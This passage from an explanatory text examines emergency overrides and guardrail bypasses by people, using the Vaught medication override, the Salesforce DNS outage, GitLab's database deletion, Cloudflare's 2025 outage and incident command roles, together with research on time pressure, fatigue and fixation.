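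If Vaught's testimony is accurate, a control meant for urgent cases had become the usual way to get a bag of fluids. She told the board that she had grown "complacent". At Rikshospitalet, researchers interviewed 17 staff who used actualisation heavily. About half found it irritating, and the other half said one gets used to it. Barrett and colleagues warn that in computing, too, break-glass use can become an everyday event and audits can become a formality.

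### Abuse, or a normal path that does not work

Frequent use of break-glass access may mean that staff are abusing it, or that the permitted way is too slow or doesn't cover their work. The remedies conflict, because closer policing further slows people who are only trying to work, while making access easier rewards those who were snooping.

In the survey of 395 Norwegian hospital staff, 17.6 per cent admitted reading a patient's record at least once out of curiosity or for another improper reason, and 26.5 per cent said that missing access kept them from doing tasks. These are shares of people, so we can't infer from them what share of uses was improper.

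The Sørlandet figures mainly suggest that the normal access route was inadequate. The most common stated reasons for exceptions were internal control or quality assurance (10,031 uses) and enquiries from the patient's clinician (6,733). Secretaries averaged 19.9 uses over the two months and senior doctors 7.6. This looks more like paperwork that the access rules had not allowed for than emergencies or widespread curiosity. When Hystad asked a panel of users to rank their difficulties, they ranked the shortage of rules granting automatic access first, though they agreed only weakly on the order. This evidence is limited because users report their own reasons, and a snooper could easily select "quality assurance".

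Better evidence would include:

- **The state of the normal path at that moment.** At Vanderbilt, the pharmacy had already approved the order, so the obstacle was the search by brand name, which a waiting-time report would have missed.
- **The link between the user and the record.** In the trial by Jiang and colleagues, 313 of the 326 repeat violations in the unwarned group involved the same patient as before, which suggests a personal interest. Gaps in the access rules should produce uses spread over many patients and concentrated in particular tasks.
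- **What happens after a repair.** If a hospital gives half its departments automatic access for one common task, and exceptions for that task fall there but not elsewhere, the path was the problem. Misuse should largely continue under other stated reasons.

A repair has to remove the need for routine exceptions without weakening patients' protection. Adding a better reason to the list makes the log more informative, but the user still has to invoke an exception. Giving everyone wider access reduces the number of exceptions, but it also leaves patients with less protection. Sørlandet did this to some extent after staff complained that the exceptions were cumbersome.

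### When review comes too late

No review can undo an irreversible action. The cabinet logged Vaught's override correctly, but even a review within the hour would have been too late for Murphey. One technician guessed that she lay alone for about 30 minutes before anyone noticed she had stopped responding.

Later patients can benefit from changes to override software. Cabinet manufacturers changed theirs to let hospitals require up to five letters for a search during an override, but not all hospitals adopted the change. KFF Health News' *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away* found at least seven other incidents since Vaught's arrest in 2019 in which staff searched with three letters or fewer and gave, or nearly gave, the wrong drug.

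If the harm can't be reversed, the check has to come before the action. Lorie Brown, a past president of the American Association of Nurse Attorneys, told NPR that nurses should never be able to get vecuronium through an override. The shop could similarly let its engineer correct the payment file alone at two in the morning, but require a second person before anyone deletes the payment database and its backups.

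## Emergency changes and the Salesforce outage of May 2021

An engineer can have all the access needed to make a change and still need permission to make it. IT departments call the process for granting this permission *change management*, and many use terms from ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services. In ITIL, a *standard change* is routine, low-risk and approved in advance, such as replacing a failed disk. A *normal change* goes through the full process each time. An *emergency change* must be made as soon as possible, usually to end or prevent an incident.

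A normal change begins with a *change request*, a written plan of the work. For example, *2025-03-17* (2025), a request at the software company GitLab to rehearse moving traffic away from a failed zone, names one person to do the work and another to review it. It also sets a start time and allows 90 minutes, including 30 minutes of downtime. A *change authority* then approves or refuses the request. For a risky change, the authority may be a change advisory board, a group from the affected teams that might meet once a week.

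Responders can't wait a week during an outage, so the emergency process shortens or postpones most of these steps. The details vary between organisations, but a typical process looks like this.

| Step | Normal change | Emergency change |
|---|---|---|
| Change request | Complete before work starts | A few lines and an incident number |
| Testing | Full tests in a copy of production | The quickest useful test, sometimes none |
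| Approval | Change authority or advisory board | One manager on call, or a small emergency board |
| Release | Gradual rollout at a scheduled time | Immediate, often with fewer stages or none |
| Afterwards | A check that the change worked | The full record, the missed tests and a review |

Organisations also differ over who may declare an emergency. If the manager on call has to do it, the engineer who wants the change can't decide on her own that it is urgent. Letting engineers declare it is faster, but the process then depends on how each engineer interprets the definition of an emergency.

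During an incident, engineers may underestimate the importance of the work left for afterwards. If the online shop's engineer corrects the database address directly on the live machines but nobody corrects the stored copy of the file, the next normal release will put the wrong address back. The team also needs to hold a *post-implementation review*, ITIL's name for the examination of a finished change, which can double as the post-use review.

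Salesforce, which sells online software for managing sales and customer service, calls its emergency change an Emergency Break Fix (EBF). The software engineer Lorin Hochstein quoted the company's definition in Surfing Complexity's *Subverting the process* (2021). An EBF is an unplanned and urgent change required to prevent or repair an incident of severity 0, 1 or 2, where 0 is the most severe. Other changes go through extensive review, and Salesforce lists "staged and staggered" production releases among its principles. Salesforce calls these slower changes "standard changes", but the ITIL term for them is "normal changes".

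### A DNS change before planned maintenance

The Domain Name System (DNS) failed at Salesforce, as it later did at Facebook. DNS translates web names into numerical addresses, and without it, customers and a company's own programs can't find services that are still running.

In May 2021, Salesforce was preparing for maintenance on a new environment in Hyperforce, its newer infrastructure built on public clouds. It needed a DNS change so that an existing Australian data centre and the new environment could find each other. According to iTnews' *Failed DNS server restarts caused Salesforce outage*, a report on the company's final root cause analysis, an engineer made the change as an emergency fix, using a script that Salesforce had run for three years without trouble. The script sent the new configuration to DNS servers in every Salesforce data centre.

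Those servers ran BIND, a common DNS program. While BIND's server process is running, it keeps a small file containing its process identification number (PID), and it deletes this file when it shuts down cleanly. The restart failed in three steps:

1. The script stopped the process without waiting long enough for it to exit cleanly and delete the PID file.
2. The startup program found the old file, which normally means that the server is already running.
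3. The startup program therefore exited without starting anything, and the server answered no more queries.

*Inside Salesforce's Global Outage*, a secondary account by ByteDance SE Lab, adds that the script could time out under heavy load. This would explain how the fault stayed hidden for years (four, according to that account).

Salesforce became aware of the disruption at 21:08 UTC on 11 May, according to a company statement reproduced in Dutch IT Leaders' *Salesforce cloud services even niet beschikbaar door DNS-probleem* (2021). Customers couldn't log in to its main sales product or its marketing, commerce and government services, though some systems were still working behind the failed login. The Spot for Pardot's *Salesforce outage and how it affected Pardot* (2021) explained that Pardot, a marketing tool, kept collecting web form submissions that its customers couldn't open.

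Salesforce's DNS specialists needed help from access control staff and data centre engineers to get into the servers, a milder form of the lockout Facebook experienced five months later. They then restored DNS by hand, one data centre at a time, according to an update from ServiceMax (2021), whose customers were also affected. As the servers came back, alerts showed that database connections had failed in several places, so the team also had to restart application servers.

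S&P Global (2021) reported measurements by ThousandEyes that put the first fix at about 23:45 UTC, roughly two and a half hours into the outage. Salesforce declared the all-clear about two and a half hours later, at 02:20 on 12 May. Heroku, a Salesforce subsidiary that hosts applications, had restored most logins by 00:20, but customers with multifactor authentication had to wait until 01:18, according to its *Degraded services around Salesforce* (2021).

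The DNS failure may also have disabled a tool meant to repair it. ByteDance SE Lab reports that the team tried to use a recovery tool that needed working DNS servers, which delayed the restoration. This is a secondary account and weak evidence for such a specific detail. Salesforce's description of manual work is consistent with the claim but does not confirm it.

There is better evidence that Salesforce lost its status page, though accounts of the cause conflict. The company's early statement attributed the loss to the DNS change, while iTnews, reporting on the final analysis, attributed it to high traffic. Both could be true, since customers who couldn't log in would have gone to the status page. Customers who tried to log in saw a notice that Salesforce was "down for maintenance", iTnews' *Salesforce cloud services go down worldwide* reported that day, and they couldn't open support cases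 either. Four years later, Salesforce had still not fully separated its status page from its services. During a disruption in June 2025, it posted updates there until the page itself was affected, according to ilert's *Postmortem Library*.

### Urgency without an incident

Salesforce said that no qualifying incident was active or imminent when the engineer used the EBF process. Nothing was down, so the loss per minute in the earlier inequality was zero. The only gain was closing the gap sooner, while the possible damage was a worldwide outage for a company with about 150,000 customers.

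The engineer may have weighed the risks differently. Planned maintenance has a date, and missing it can delay other teams even if no customer notices. After three years of successful runs, an error would have seemed very unlikely. This kind of urgency is real, but it does not meet Salesforce's definition of an emergency. Some organisations have an *expedited* class for such changes, which suits a deadline much better than a process designed for outages. The request moves to the front of the queue but still goes through review and a gradual rollout.

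It is also unclear whether the engineer declared an emergency. A commenter on Hochstein's post pointed out that Salesforce might count every change released without stages as an EBF, or the engineer might have had to invoke a special procedure. If there was a form to fill in, somebody made a false declaration, but if Salesforce applied the label automatically because of how the change was released, the engineer may never have claimed that there was an emergency.

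### Which check would have caught the fault

Salesforce could have required an open incident number before its systems accepted an EBF, much as Google does for access to its most sensitive services. This check would have sent the change back to the normal process, where a staggered release would probably have exposed the fault on the first few servers. But in a real emergency, the change would have passed the check, and the same script could still have stopped the same servers.

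The requirement is also hard to apply to incidents that haven't happened yet. In another Salesforce outage, which ThousandEyes analysed, a configuration error prevented core application servers from starting after midnight UTC on 1 October. A few hours later, staff received alerts about a handful of test environments, but customers were not yet affected. An emergency change at that point would have met Salesforce's definition because an incident was imminent, but there might have been no incident number to cite.

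A staged emergency path would have dealt with both situations. The engineer sends the change to ten servers, checks that each one still answers queries, and continues only if they all do. If the fault stops 30 per cent of servers at random, trying one server would reveal it 30 per cent of the time, while trying ten would reveal it about 97 per cent of the time. If the check takes five minutes, an engineer preparing for maintenance can easily fit it in. In an outage costing $10,000 a minute, it would cost $50,000, which is still worth paying to remove a 1 per cent risk of more than $5 million in damage.

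The servers in the first stage have to be typical, however. If heavy load triggered the fault, ten servers in a quiet data centre might all restart correctly, and the engineer would then send the change everywhere, wrongly believing it was safe. Sending it everywhere may also have been unnecessary. The change was for a connection between one Australian data centre and one new environment, so most of the servers that received it probably did not need it that day.

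Testing the restart beforehand would have helped only if the test included realistic load, since the problem had not appeared in three years of ordinary use. A more robust startup program would check whether a process with the recorded PID exists, rather than relying on the file. That would be a good repair for this fault, but it would not protect the company from other unknown faults.

The staged path is the best of these checks because it works even when the engineer misjudges the urgency and nobody has foreseen the fault. But it has to be easy to use. The same commenter inferred that staggering the DNS change required more manual work. An engineer might therefore have thought a mistake in the manual stages was more likely than a failure in a familiar script. Salesforce's analysis partly supports this reading, since it listed the lack of safe automation for DNS changes as a contributing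 factor.

Cloudflare has since tackled a similar problem with Snapstone, a tool that gives configuration changes a gradual rollout, health monitoring and automatic rollback by default. Before Snapstone, each team had to do considerable work itself to get these protections.

### The dispute over discipline

Salesforce concluded in its final analysis that the engineer had "subverted the known policy", and said it had taken disciplinary action to prevent a recurrence. It argued that the policy reserved EBFs for serious incidents, that there was no such incident, and that using the process had let the change avoid extensive review. Darryn Dieken, the company's Chief Availability Officer, said in a briefing that the employee had chosen a global deployment "for whatever reason that we don't understand".

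There is a reasonable case for disciplining people who falsely declare an emergency. An emergency process lets people move faster if they honestly declare an emergency, and if false declarations have no consequences, anyone in a hurry can make one. Colleagues who wait for review then look slow. Even aviation, which critics of blame often treat as a model, leaves some room for personal fault. *Learning from Cyber Incidents* (Knake, Shostack and Wheeler, 2021) proposed adapting aviation's methods of investigation to computer security. Its chapter *What investigative techniques should be used?* notes that US accident investigators might fault a pilot for flying without an instrument rating in conditions that require one.

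Several reliability engineers objected strongly. Many in their field favour *blameless review*, in which reviewers try to establish why an action made sense to the person at the time and avoid punishment so that people will speak openly. Hochstein complained that Salesforce had given no hint of the engineer's reasoning. He wanted to know whether engineers commonly circumvented the process and whether this one was under unusual time pressure. He argued that a public analysis should reassure customers that a company can handle future incidents, but this one filled him "with dread" because Salesforce seemed uninterested in how its staff actually worked.

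SRE Weekly's *Issue #272* (2021) expressed dismay at hearing such language from an executive responsible for reliability. It also quoted a Twitter reply that suggested anyone looking for a culprit might try the executive in charge of a system so fragile that one engineer could do this much damage, but added that it is never that simple.

Knake and colleagues said that blaming one engineer in a large company was an oversimplification, because pressure from managers or local custom often leads to such errors. They recommended "five whys", a technique in which investigators keep asking why until they reach something worth changing. They also noted that Salesforce never explained in its public analysis why the engineer had made the change that way. Critics of blame disagree about the technique. In a conference talk, Reed and Finn-Braun associated five whys with an "old view of human error", in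 which investigators ask a team why it failed to notice something.

The objection to Salesforce's public account is stronger than the objection to discipline itself. A company can reasonably punish someone for knowingly making a false declaration, but it first has to find out whether that happened. Dieken's remark suggests that Salesforce did not understand the engineer's decision at the time. The company could have answered Hochstein's first question by counting recent EBFs that had no qualifying incident. If there were hundreds, the engineer was following a local custom that managers had let grow, whereas the case for individual responsibility would be much stronger if this was the only one.

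Discipline alone is also not enough, because Salesforce's analysis listed insufficient guardrails to enforce the change process as another contributing factor. The company also removed the script and suspended all DNS changes. The suspension prevented a repeat in the short term, but it delayed necessary changes, which could make them more urgent by the time they resumed.

Hochstein worried most about the next engineer, who would face consequences both for working too slowly and for bypassing a process too slow to meet the deadline. Punishing engineers for taking the shortcut does not relieve that pressure unless the company also makes the permitted process faster.

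## What time pressure, fatigue and fixation do to operators

In the inequality L × t > p × D, p is the added chance of a harmful error, which an engineer can only guess during an incident. Psychologists and safety engineers have studied three conditions that affect p. *Time pressure* means having less time than careful work needs. *Fatigue* comes from lost sleep and from working at hours when the body expects to sleep. *Fixation* means holding to a first diagnosis or plan despite evidence against it. Incidents make all three more likely. Every minute of downtime costs money, a half-broken service can get worse while people study it, and no single engineer understands all of a large system.

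### Time pressure and the factor of 11

People who hurry usually make more errors, partly because they skip the checks that would have caught them. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel calls this the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. Hurrying can be sensible, since an engineer who tests every theory before acting leaves users without a service in the meantime.

Analysts in nuclear power, rail and other hazardous industries put numbers on the trade. One widely used method is the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Jerry Williams first proposed in 1985. The assessor picks a basic error probability for the type of task, then multiplies it by a factor for each condition that makes errors more likely:

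P = P₀ × [(m₁ − 1)a₁ + 1] × [(m₂ − 1)a₂ + 1] × …

P₀ is the basic probability and m is the largest multiplier HEART allows for a condition. The assessor sets a, a number between 0 and 1, according to how far the condition applies.

For a shortage of time to detect and correct errors, HEART's maximum multiplier, m, is 11. The online shop's engineer is restoring a configuration file. HEART's basic error probability for restoring a system by following a procedure, with some checking, is 0.003, or 0.3 per cent. If the assessor judges that the shortage of time has half its full effect, the factor is (11 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 6, and the error probability rises to 1.8 per cent.

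Few conditions multiply the probability of human error more than a shortage of time. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) lists a multiplier of 17 for unfamiliarity with the task but only 2 for high emotional stress. If these figures are roughly right, an engineer's stress matters less than whether she has time to reread the command before running it.

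However, the evidence for the time-pressure multiplier of 11 is thin. Bell and Williams reviewed about 25,000 papers and kept the 180 with usable error counts, representative participants and at least ten people in each condition. That is an average of fewer than five papers for each of HEART's 38 conditions. They left 32 of the multipliers unchanged, either because new studies supported them or because nothing new contradicted them. They write that research puts the effect of time pressure at about 11, but they cite no particular study. Williams was also reviewing his own method, and his company paid part of the cost.

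HEART has done reasonably well in an independent test. In 1997 Barry Kirwan and colleagues had ten assessors apply it to 30 tasks without knowing the true error rates, and the estimates correlated significantly with those rates. This supports the method as a whole more than any one multiplier. The multiplication can also produce probabilities above 1. In *Estimating the impact of label design*, a study of drug administration, four conditions raised a basic probability of 0.002 to 1.33, which the researchers had to treat as 1.

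Nuclear safety specialists have the same trouble finding data. In 2004, a working group of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2015) identified the scarcity of empirical data on human performance as a significant challenge. The US regulator, the NRC, has since built a collection that combines operating records, simulator results and experiments with expert judgement. The factor of 11 is therefore better treated as an informed opinion that shortage of time is among the worst conditions to work in. It also describes people, so it doesn't show how language model agents respond to a deadline.

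Studies of software work are closer to the engineer's situation but less exact. *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017) describes Cataldo's analysis of more than 200 projects at one global organisation. He found that time pressure and an uneven spread of staff across sites affected the most significant source of errors. But he measured time pressure by the monthly variation in the number of completed tasks, which is very different from a ten-minute deadline. The review also covers simulated projects in which urgency led people to make unverified assumptions and focus too much on the technical solution.

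*Rapid makes risky*, an experiment included in the 2019 systematic review *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, found that time pressure increases risk seeking when people decide from experience. An engineer whose last 20 bypasses all went well is also relying on experience when deciding whether to bypass a guardrail again.

### Fatigue and the hour of the night

Dawson and Reid (1997), in *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment*, kept 40 people awake for 28 hours and, on another occasion, gave them alcohol at regular intervals. Both times, they tested the participants' hand-eye coordination on a computer. After 17 hours awake, people performed about as badly as they did with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05 per cent. After 24 hours, the equivalent was about 0.10 per cent, which is over the drink-driving limit in most countries.

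Fatigue also affects performance in real work. In *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units*, Landrigan and colleagues (2004) found that first-year doctors made 36 per cent more serious errors on a schedule that included shifts of 24 hours or more than on one that did not.

Bell and Williams multiply the error probability by 1.2 for every 24 hours of lost sleep, so two lost nights would multiply it by 1.44. This is a smaller effect than the comparison with alcohol suggests, partly because they counted only errors and left out slower reactions and other measures of performance.

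The estimated effect of time of day is much larger than that of time spent awake. People are most reliable at around 16:00 and least reliable at around 03:00, when errors are about 2.4 times as likely. The two effects are hard to separate outside a laboratory, since someone who got up at 07:00 and is still repairing a server at 03:00 has been awake for 20 hours. But if the estimate holds, even a well-rested engineer is at a disadvantage when an alert wakes her at 03:00. A company with offices on two continents could hand the repair to someone for whom it is mid-afternoon.

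We can put these figures into the earlier inequality. Suppose again that the outage costs $20,000 a minute, the bypass saves 15 minutes, and an error would cause $5 million in damage. The bypass removes a colleague's check, and HEART's multiplier for little or no independent checking is 3.

| Chance of an error | At 16:00 | At 03:00 |
|---|---|---|
| With a colleague's check | 1.8% | 4.3% |
| Without it | 5.4% | 13.0% |
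| Added by skipping the check | 3.6 points | 8.6 points |
| Expected added damage | $180,000 | $432,000 |

The bypass gains $300,000 at either hour, but the expected added damage is below that in the afternoon and above it at night, so the bypass loses money only at night. This result is sensitive to the assumption that every error does the full $5 million of damage and to the assessor's judgement that the shortage of time was half as severe as it could be. With the full multiplier of 11, the expected added damage at 16:00 would be $330,000, and the bypass would lose money in the afternoon too.

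### Three ways to stay wrong

De Keyser and Woods (1990), in *Fixation Errors*, described three patterns in which operators fail to revise a mistaken view of a situation.

- *This and nothing else.* Operators settle on one explanation or goal and seem unable to consider another. Cloudflare's engineers came near to this in November 2025, when they took the effects of a faulty file for an attack.
- *Everything but this.* Operators try one explanation after another but never the right one. At GitLab in January 2017, engineers looked for the fault in a copying program that was only waiting.
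- *Everything is OK.* Operators discount signs that something is wrong. In August 2003, alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company. The operators did not realise it for more than an hour, although people outside the control room telephoned about problems on the grid. The blackout that followed cut off about 50 million people.

The second pattern looks like the opposite of fixation, and some researchers treat it as a separate failing called *thematic vagabonding*. The engineer drops each theory at the first contrary sign and never examines any of them properly. It is hard to avoid both failings, because the engineer has to stay with a theory long enough to examine it without ignoring signs that it is wrong.

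*Fixation bias in healthcare* (2023), guidance from the French health authority, Haute Autorité de Santé, attributes fixation to limited mental capacity. People face more data than they can analyse and cannot reason through every decision step by step, so they rely on mental shortcuts that usually work but sometimes lead to fixation.

Psychologists can produce fixation in the laboratory with insight problems, puzzles in which the obvious approach fails. *No simple fix for fixation errors* (2010) uses experiments on one such puzzle to look for remedies that anaesthetists could apply. Unlike an incident, though, a puzzle has a known answer, and nobody loses money while the participant thinks. Such experiments can show how fixation arises, but an organisation can't use them to estimate how many minutes it adds to an outage, or how much it would gain from countermeasures such as an incident commander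 who stays out of the technical work.

### Cloudflare suspects an attack

At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, Cloudflare changed the permissions on a database. A query that built a configuration file for detecting automated traffic then began to return duplicate rows. The file doubled in size and exceeded a limit in the traffic-routing software, which crashed. Visitors to customers' sites began to see errors at 11:28.

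Cloudflare (2025) acknowledged in its report, published the same day, that its responders first suspected a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a service with traffic from many machines. They had three reasons:

- The network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal fault. The query ran every five minutes, and the file came out good or bad depending on which part of the database cluster ran it.
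- Cloudflare's status page went down at the same time. The company hosts it entirely outside its own infrastructure, so an attacker seemed a natural explanation. It was a coincidence.
- There had been a recent series of very large attacks, and people in the incident chat room worried that this was the next one.

The first clue came from a guardrail, the gradual rollout of Cloudflare's permission change. For a while only some parts of the cluster produced bad files, so the fault was intermittent and harder to recognise. Gradual rollout protects a system best when the people watching it know which change is in progress and can connect the symptoms to it.

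From 11:32 to 13:05 the team investigated Workers KV, a storage service that was failing because the routing software had failed. They tried redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. At 13:05 they made Workers KV and Cloudflare's sign-in product bypass the current version of the routing software, which reduced the harm before they knew the cause. By 13:37 they were confident that the file was the cause, and at 14:30 a correct version of the file restored most traffic.

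The team therefore took a little over two hours to identify the right file and another 53 minutes to restore most services. Cloudflare has not said how long the responders believed they were under attack, so we don't know how much of those two hours that theory accounts for. The visible trouble in Workers KV would probably have misled them for a time even without that theory. It is also doubtful that this was fixation in the strict sense, since the responders had real evidence for an attack and did change their minds.

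### GitLab deletes its own database

GitLab kept the GitLab.com database on a primary server, db1, and a standby copy on a secondary server, db2. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) gives the following sequence of events, with approximate times in UTC.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17:20 | An engineer takes a snapshot of the production database and loads it into a test environment. This normally happens automatically at 01:00, but the engineer wants fresher data for a load-balancing experiment. |
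| 19:00 | Load on the database rises, and many users can't post comments. GitLab suspects spam. Part of the load comes from a program deleting the account of a GitLab employee, whom a troll had reported for abuse. Getting the load under control takes several hours. |
| 23:00 | The standby falls so far behind that db1 has already removed records that db2 needs. An engineer wipes db2 to copy everything again, but the copying program hangs without a useful message. |
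| 23:00 to 23:30 | After several tries, the program reports too few available connections. The engineers raise the limit from 3 to 32. The database then refuses to restart until they cut another setting from 8,000 to 2,000. The copying still does not start. |
| 23:30 | An engineer suspects that the failed attempts left files behind on db2, and deletes the database directory. The command runs on db1. |

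According to GitLab's first notice (2017), the engineer noticed and stopped the command at 23:27, when only about 4.5 of some 300 gigabytes remained.

The copying program was working normally, waiting silently for the primary server to start sending data. A colleague who was not there that evening knew it did this, but neither GitLab's instructions nor the program's official documentation explained it clearly. The engineers had considered connection limits, other settings and leftover files. Deleting the directory would have been unnecessary even on the right server.

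Waiting would also have done fairly little harm, because db1 still held the live data. The standby's failure was a good reason to repair it soon, but an even better reason to be careful, since db1 now held the only up-to-date copy.

Fatigue's role is less certain. InfoQ's headline, *Fatigue, Spam, and Lack of Backups Take down GitLab.com* (2017), lists it first, but GitLab's postmortem does not mention it. According to the first notice, the person who stopped the deletion had also made the snapshot about six hours earlier. He had had a long evening, but that doesn't show that a more rested engineer would have checked the server's name.

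The engineers then went to look for backups.

- The daily backup program had been failing because it was built for version 9.2 of the database software, while GitLab ran version 9.6. The storage that should have held the backups was empty.
- Emails should have warned of those failures, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the required authentication.
- GitLab had never enabled its cloud provider's disk snapshots for the database servers, because it assumed that the other backups were enough.
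- The standby could not help because the engineers had already wiped it.

The best remaining copy was the snapshot from 17:20. GitLab restored it, but copying the data alone took around 18 hours because the disks in the test environment were slow. The site was working again at about 18:00 the next day. GitLab lost the database changes made after the snapshot and estimated that the loss affected at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Code repositories were safe because GitLab stored them separately. Without the snapshot, which somebody happened to make for an unrelated experiment, GitLab would have lost almost 24 hours of data.

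No control stopped the engineer's command, so there was no guardrail to bypass and this was not a misuse of break-glass access. Afterwards GitLab planned to make each server's name more obvious on screen, take hourly snapshots and make someone responsible for data durability. It decided not to focus on blocking dangerous commands, reasoning that this would protect only against those particular commands. That is a good argument for better backups, but it doesn't rule out requiring a second person's approval before anyone deletes a primary database. Approval might take a minute, which is far less time than the restoration, which took most of a day.

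### How Etsy's engineers found a fault in half an hour

Postmortems like GitLab's describe decisions after the fact. In his Lund University master's thesis, *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, Allspaw (2015) tried to reconstruct more closely the decisions engineers made during an outage at the online marketplace Etsy on 4 December 2014, in the Christmas shopping season. He used chat transcripts, alerts, records of code changes and logs of the graphs engineers had viewed, then used these records as prompts when he interviewed the engineers.

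*Trade-offs under pressure* (2020), a summary of the thesis, gives the times. At 1:06 pm Eastern time, people reported that the homepage was showing generic items instead of personalised ones. By 1:18 engineers had noticed that a request for sidebar data had become very slow, and a minute later they were discussing whether to switch the sidebar off. At 1:24 someone suggested a featured shop might be the cause. By 1:32 they had traced the errors to one closed shop, and at 1:36 they found that a post on Etsy's blog linked to it. The site did not cache the resulting error, so every page view sent a new request. They took the post down and, between 2:00 and 2:15, brought back the sidebar without its blog section.

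The eight engineers involved discussed five theories. They looked for evidence to confirm or refute each one, and they dropped the theory about the featured shop when the blog post explained the errors better. Most of their actions were meant to limit the harm, and they left full recovery for later.

Allspaw identified four rules of thumb that engineers used. They first looked for a recent change that matched the symptoms. If they found none, they widened the search to anything they could think of. They chose where to look based on what came to mind most easily, often a recent incident or a painful old one. When they changed code, they relied on a colleague's review more than on automated tests, and twice they released a change without waiting for the tests to finish.

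The third rule fits Cloudflare's mistake well, because everybody remembered recent attacks. The first rule might have helped, since the permission change had gone out 23 minutes before the errors began. But a change to database permissions does not look like a probable cause of crashes in traffic-routing software.

The fourth rule replaces automated tests with a colleague's review. A colleague can judge in seconds whether a change makes sense, but tests can catch a side effect that neither the colleague nor the change's author thought of. Both untested releases at Etsy turned out well, but two releases in one incident are too few to show that skipping the tests is safe.

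In *The Secret Lives of SREs*, Maguire drew on 62 cases of incident response in four organisations to study the extra work of coordination, such as finding the right people and keeping them informed. This takes little effort on an ordinary day, but when the pace is fast it can overload people who already have too much to do.

Extra people can increase the chance of error, which complicates the advice to call for help. HEART multiplies the chance of error by 1.2 for each unnecessary extra person, although the only recent study behind the figure concerned driving tests, in which candidates failed 1.29 times as often when a second candidate was present. The psychologist Gary Klein has argued that teams also bring wider attention and more expertise. GitLab's engineers needed one particular colleague who knew how the copying program behaved, and a larger group would have helped only if it had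 included someone with that knowledge.

### Counting the errors made during response

Engineers often say that many of the most destructive errors happen during an incident. GitLab's deletion is a clear example, but there seems to be no reliable count of how often a response causes or worsens an outage.

General figures for human error do not show how often operators make mistakes while responding to an incident. Surveys in aviation have attributed more than 70 per cent of incidents to the crew, but that total combines errors that started the trouble with errors made while dealing with it. BYU's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31*, an entry in a collection of incident summaries, records that the GitLab engineer deleted the data during mitigation. Someone could count such entries across the collection, but the count would cover only incidents that companies chose to publish, and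 a company is more likely to write at length about a spectacular mistake than about a routine repair.

The share of errors that happen during incidents could also mislead. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 destructive errors happen during incidents, and incidents take up 2 per cent of its engineers' working time. Most errors happen outside incidents, but the hourly rate is 21 times higher during them. Part of the difference would come from the work, since engineers restart, delete and reconfigure far more during an outage. To isolate the effect of pressure, a researcher would need records of the commands engineers ran and would have to compare similar ones in both settings. Chat logs, the usual source for studies of incidents, don't directly record what engineers did.

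### Hindsight, and the repairs that work

The main objection to learning about error from postmortems is *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once we know it. The danger is obvious to a reader who knows that the command ran on db1, but the engineer saw a stalled copy and believed he was on db2.

In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook argue for the idea of *local rationality*, that people act sensibly given what they know and want at the time. They recall that the astronomer Maskelyne dismissed his assistant Kinnebrook in 1796 because Kinnebrook's observations did not match his own. Another astronomer, Bessel, later studied the case and found systematic factors that made such observations imprecise. Human factors specialists have increasingly turned to systematic explanations too, and *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* urges them to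 look beyond individual error to failures of whole systems.

The objection is strong against the word "fixation", because reviewers use it when someone's theory turned out wrong and call the same behaviour persistence when the theory was right. If Cloudflare had really been under attack, its engineers' suspicion would look like good judgement. If one of Etsy's untested releases had broken the checkout, a reviewer would probably have called the release reckless.

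The objection about hindsight applies less to the physical facts. An engineer did delete the wrong directory, whatever we think of his reasons. The objection also applies less to the laboratory findings on sleep than to postmortems, because the researchers chose the conditions before they knew the results.

Postmortems are also biased because they leave out most of the incidents that responders stopped early. At a workshop of the SNAFUcatchers, a group of companies and researchers who study how people keep digital services running, each company's team described an anomaly it had resolved before any service went down. Customers never noticed these events, so nobody outside the companies would have counted them as successes. Cloudflare's improvised bypass at 13:05 and Etsy's partly disabled sidebar also reduced harm, but they were recorded only because the incidents were serious for other reasons.

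There is no better data on how often such improvisation saves a system than on how often it does damage. A company could learn something about both by studying a few ordinary, successful repairs the way Allspaw studied the Etsy outage, showing the engineers the logs while they still remember what they were thinking.

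## How incident command separates deciding from executing

The GitLab engineer who decided to delete a database directory also ran the command, and nobody else had to agree first. *Incident command* assigns deciding and executing to different people. The *incident commander* directs the response and decides what to do, but does not normally carry out the technical work.

### From wildfires to software

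Firefighters in California developed incident command to solve a different problem, poor coordination between agencies. Between 22 September and 4 October 1970, 17 major wildfires in the south of the state burned half a million acres, destroyed nearly 700 buildings and killed 16 people. Chase's *FIRESCOPE* (1980), a report for the US Forest Service, explained that the fire agencies cooperated willingly but had no central source of information and could not plan together. Their radio channels were overloaded, and they used different terms and chains of command. Fire engines from two departments sometimes passed each other, each heading for a fire closer to the other's station, according to Increment's *Embrace your inner incident commander* (2021).

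The agencies then designed the Incident Command System (ICS), which gave them a common vocabulary, structure and procedures. FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System* records that they agreed on the terminology in 1976 and first used parts of the system on real fires in 1978. Cal OES's *The History of FIRESCOPE in California* notes that ICS later became the model for the US National Incident Management System.

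Software companies have adopted only a few of the 36 named roles in the full Incident Command System (ICS), and they have given the system a new purpose. The agencies' main problem in 1970 was coordination, but a software company may also want a commander to stop an engineer from acting on a wrong theory.

### The roles, and who may change production

Google and PagerDuty, a company that sells software for alerting on-call engineers, have published the best-known versions. The table draws on Google's *Managing Incidents* and *Incident Response*, and PagerDuty's *Incident Commander* and *Different Roles*.

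| Role | Google | PagerDuty |
|---|---|---|
| Incident commander | Directs the response and holds every role not yet given to someone else | Makes the final decisions, but does not check graphs, read logs or make repairs |
| Operations | An operations lead, whose team makes the changes | Subject matter experts, usually the on-call engineer for each service |
| Communications | A communications lead | Separate liaisons for customers and for other teams |
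| Record | A live document, which is the commander's responsibility | A scribe, who notes key actions as they happen |

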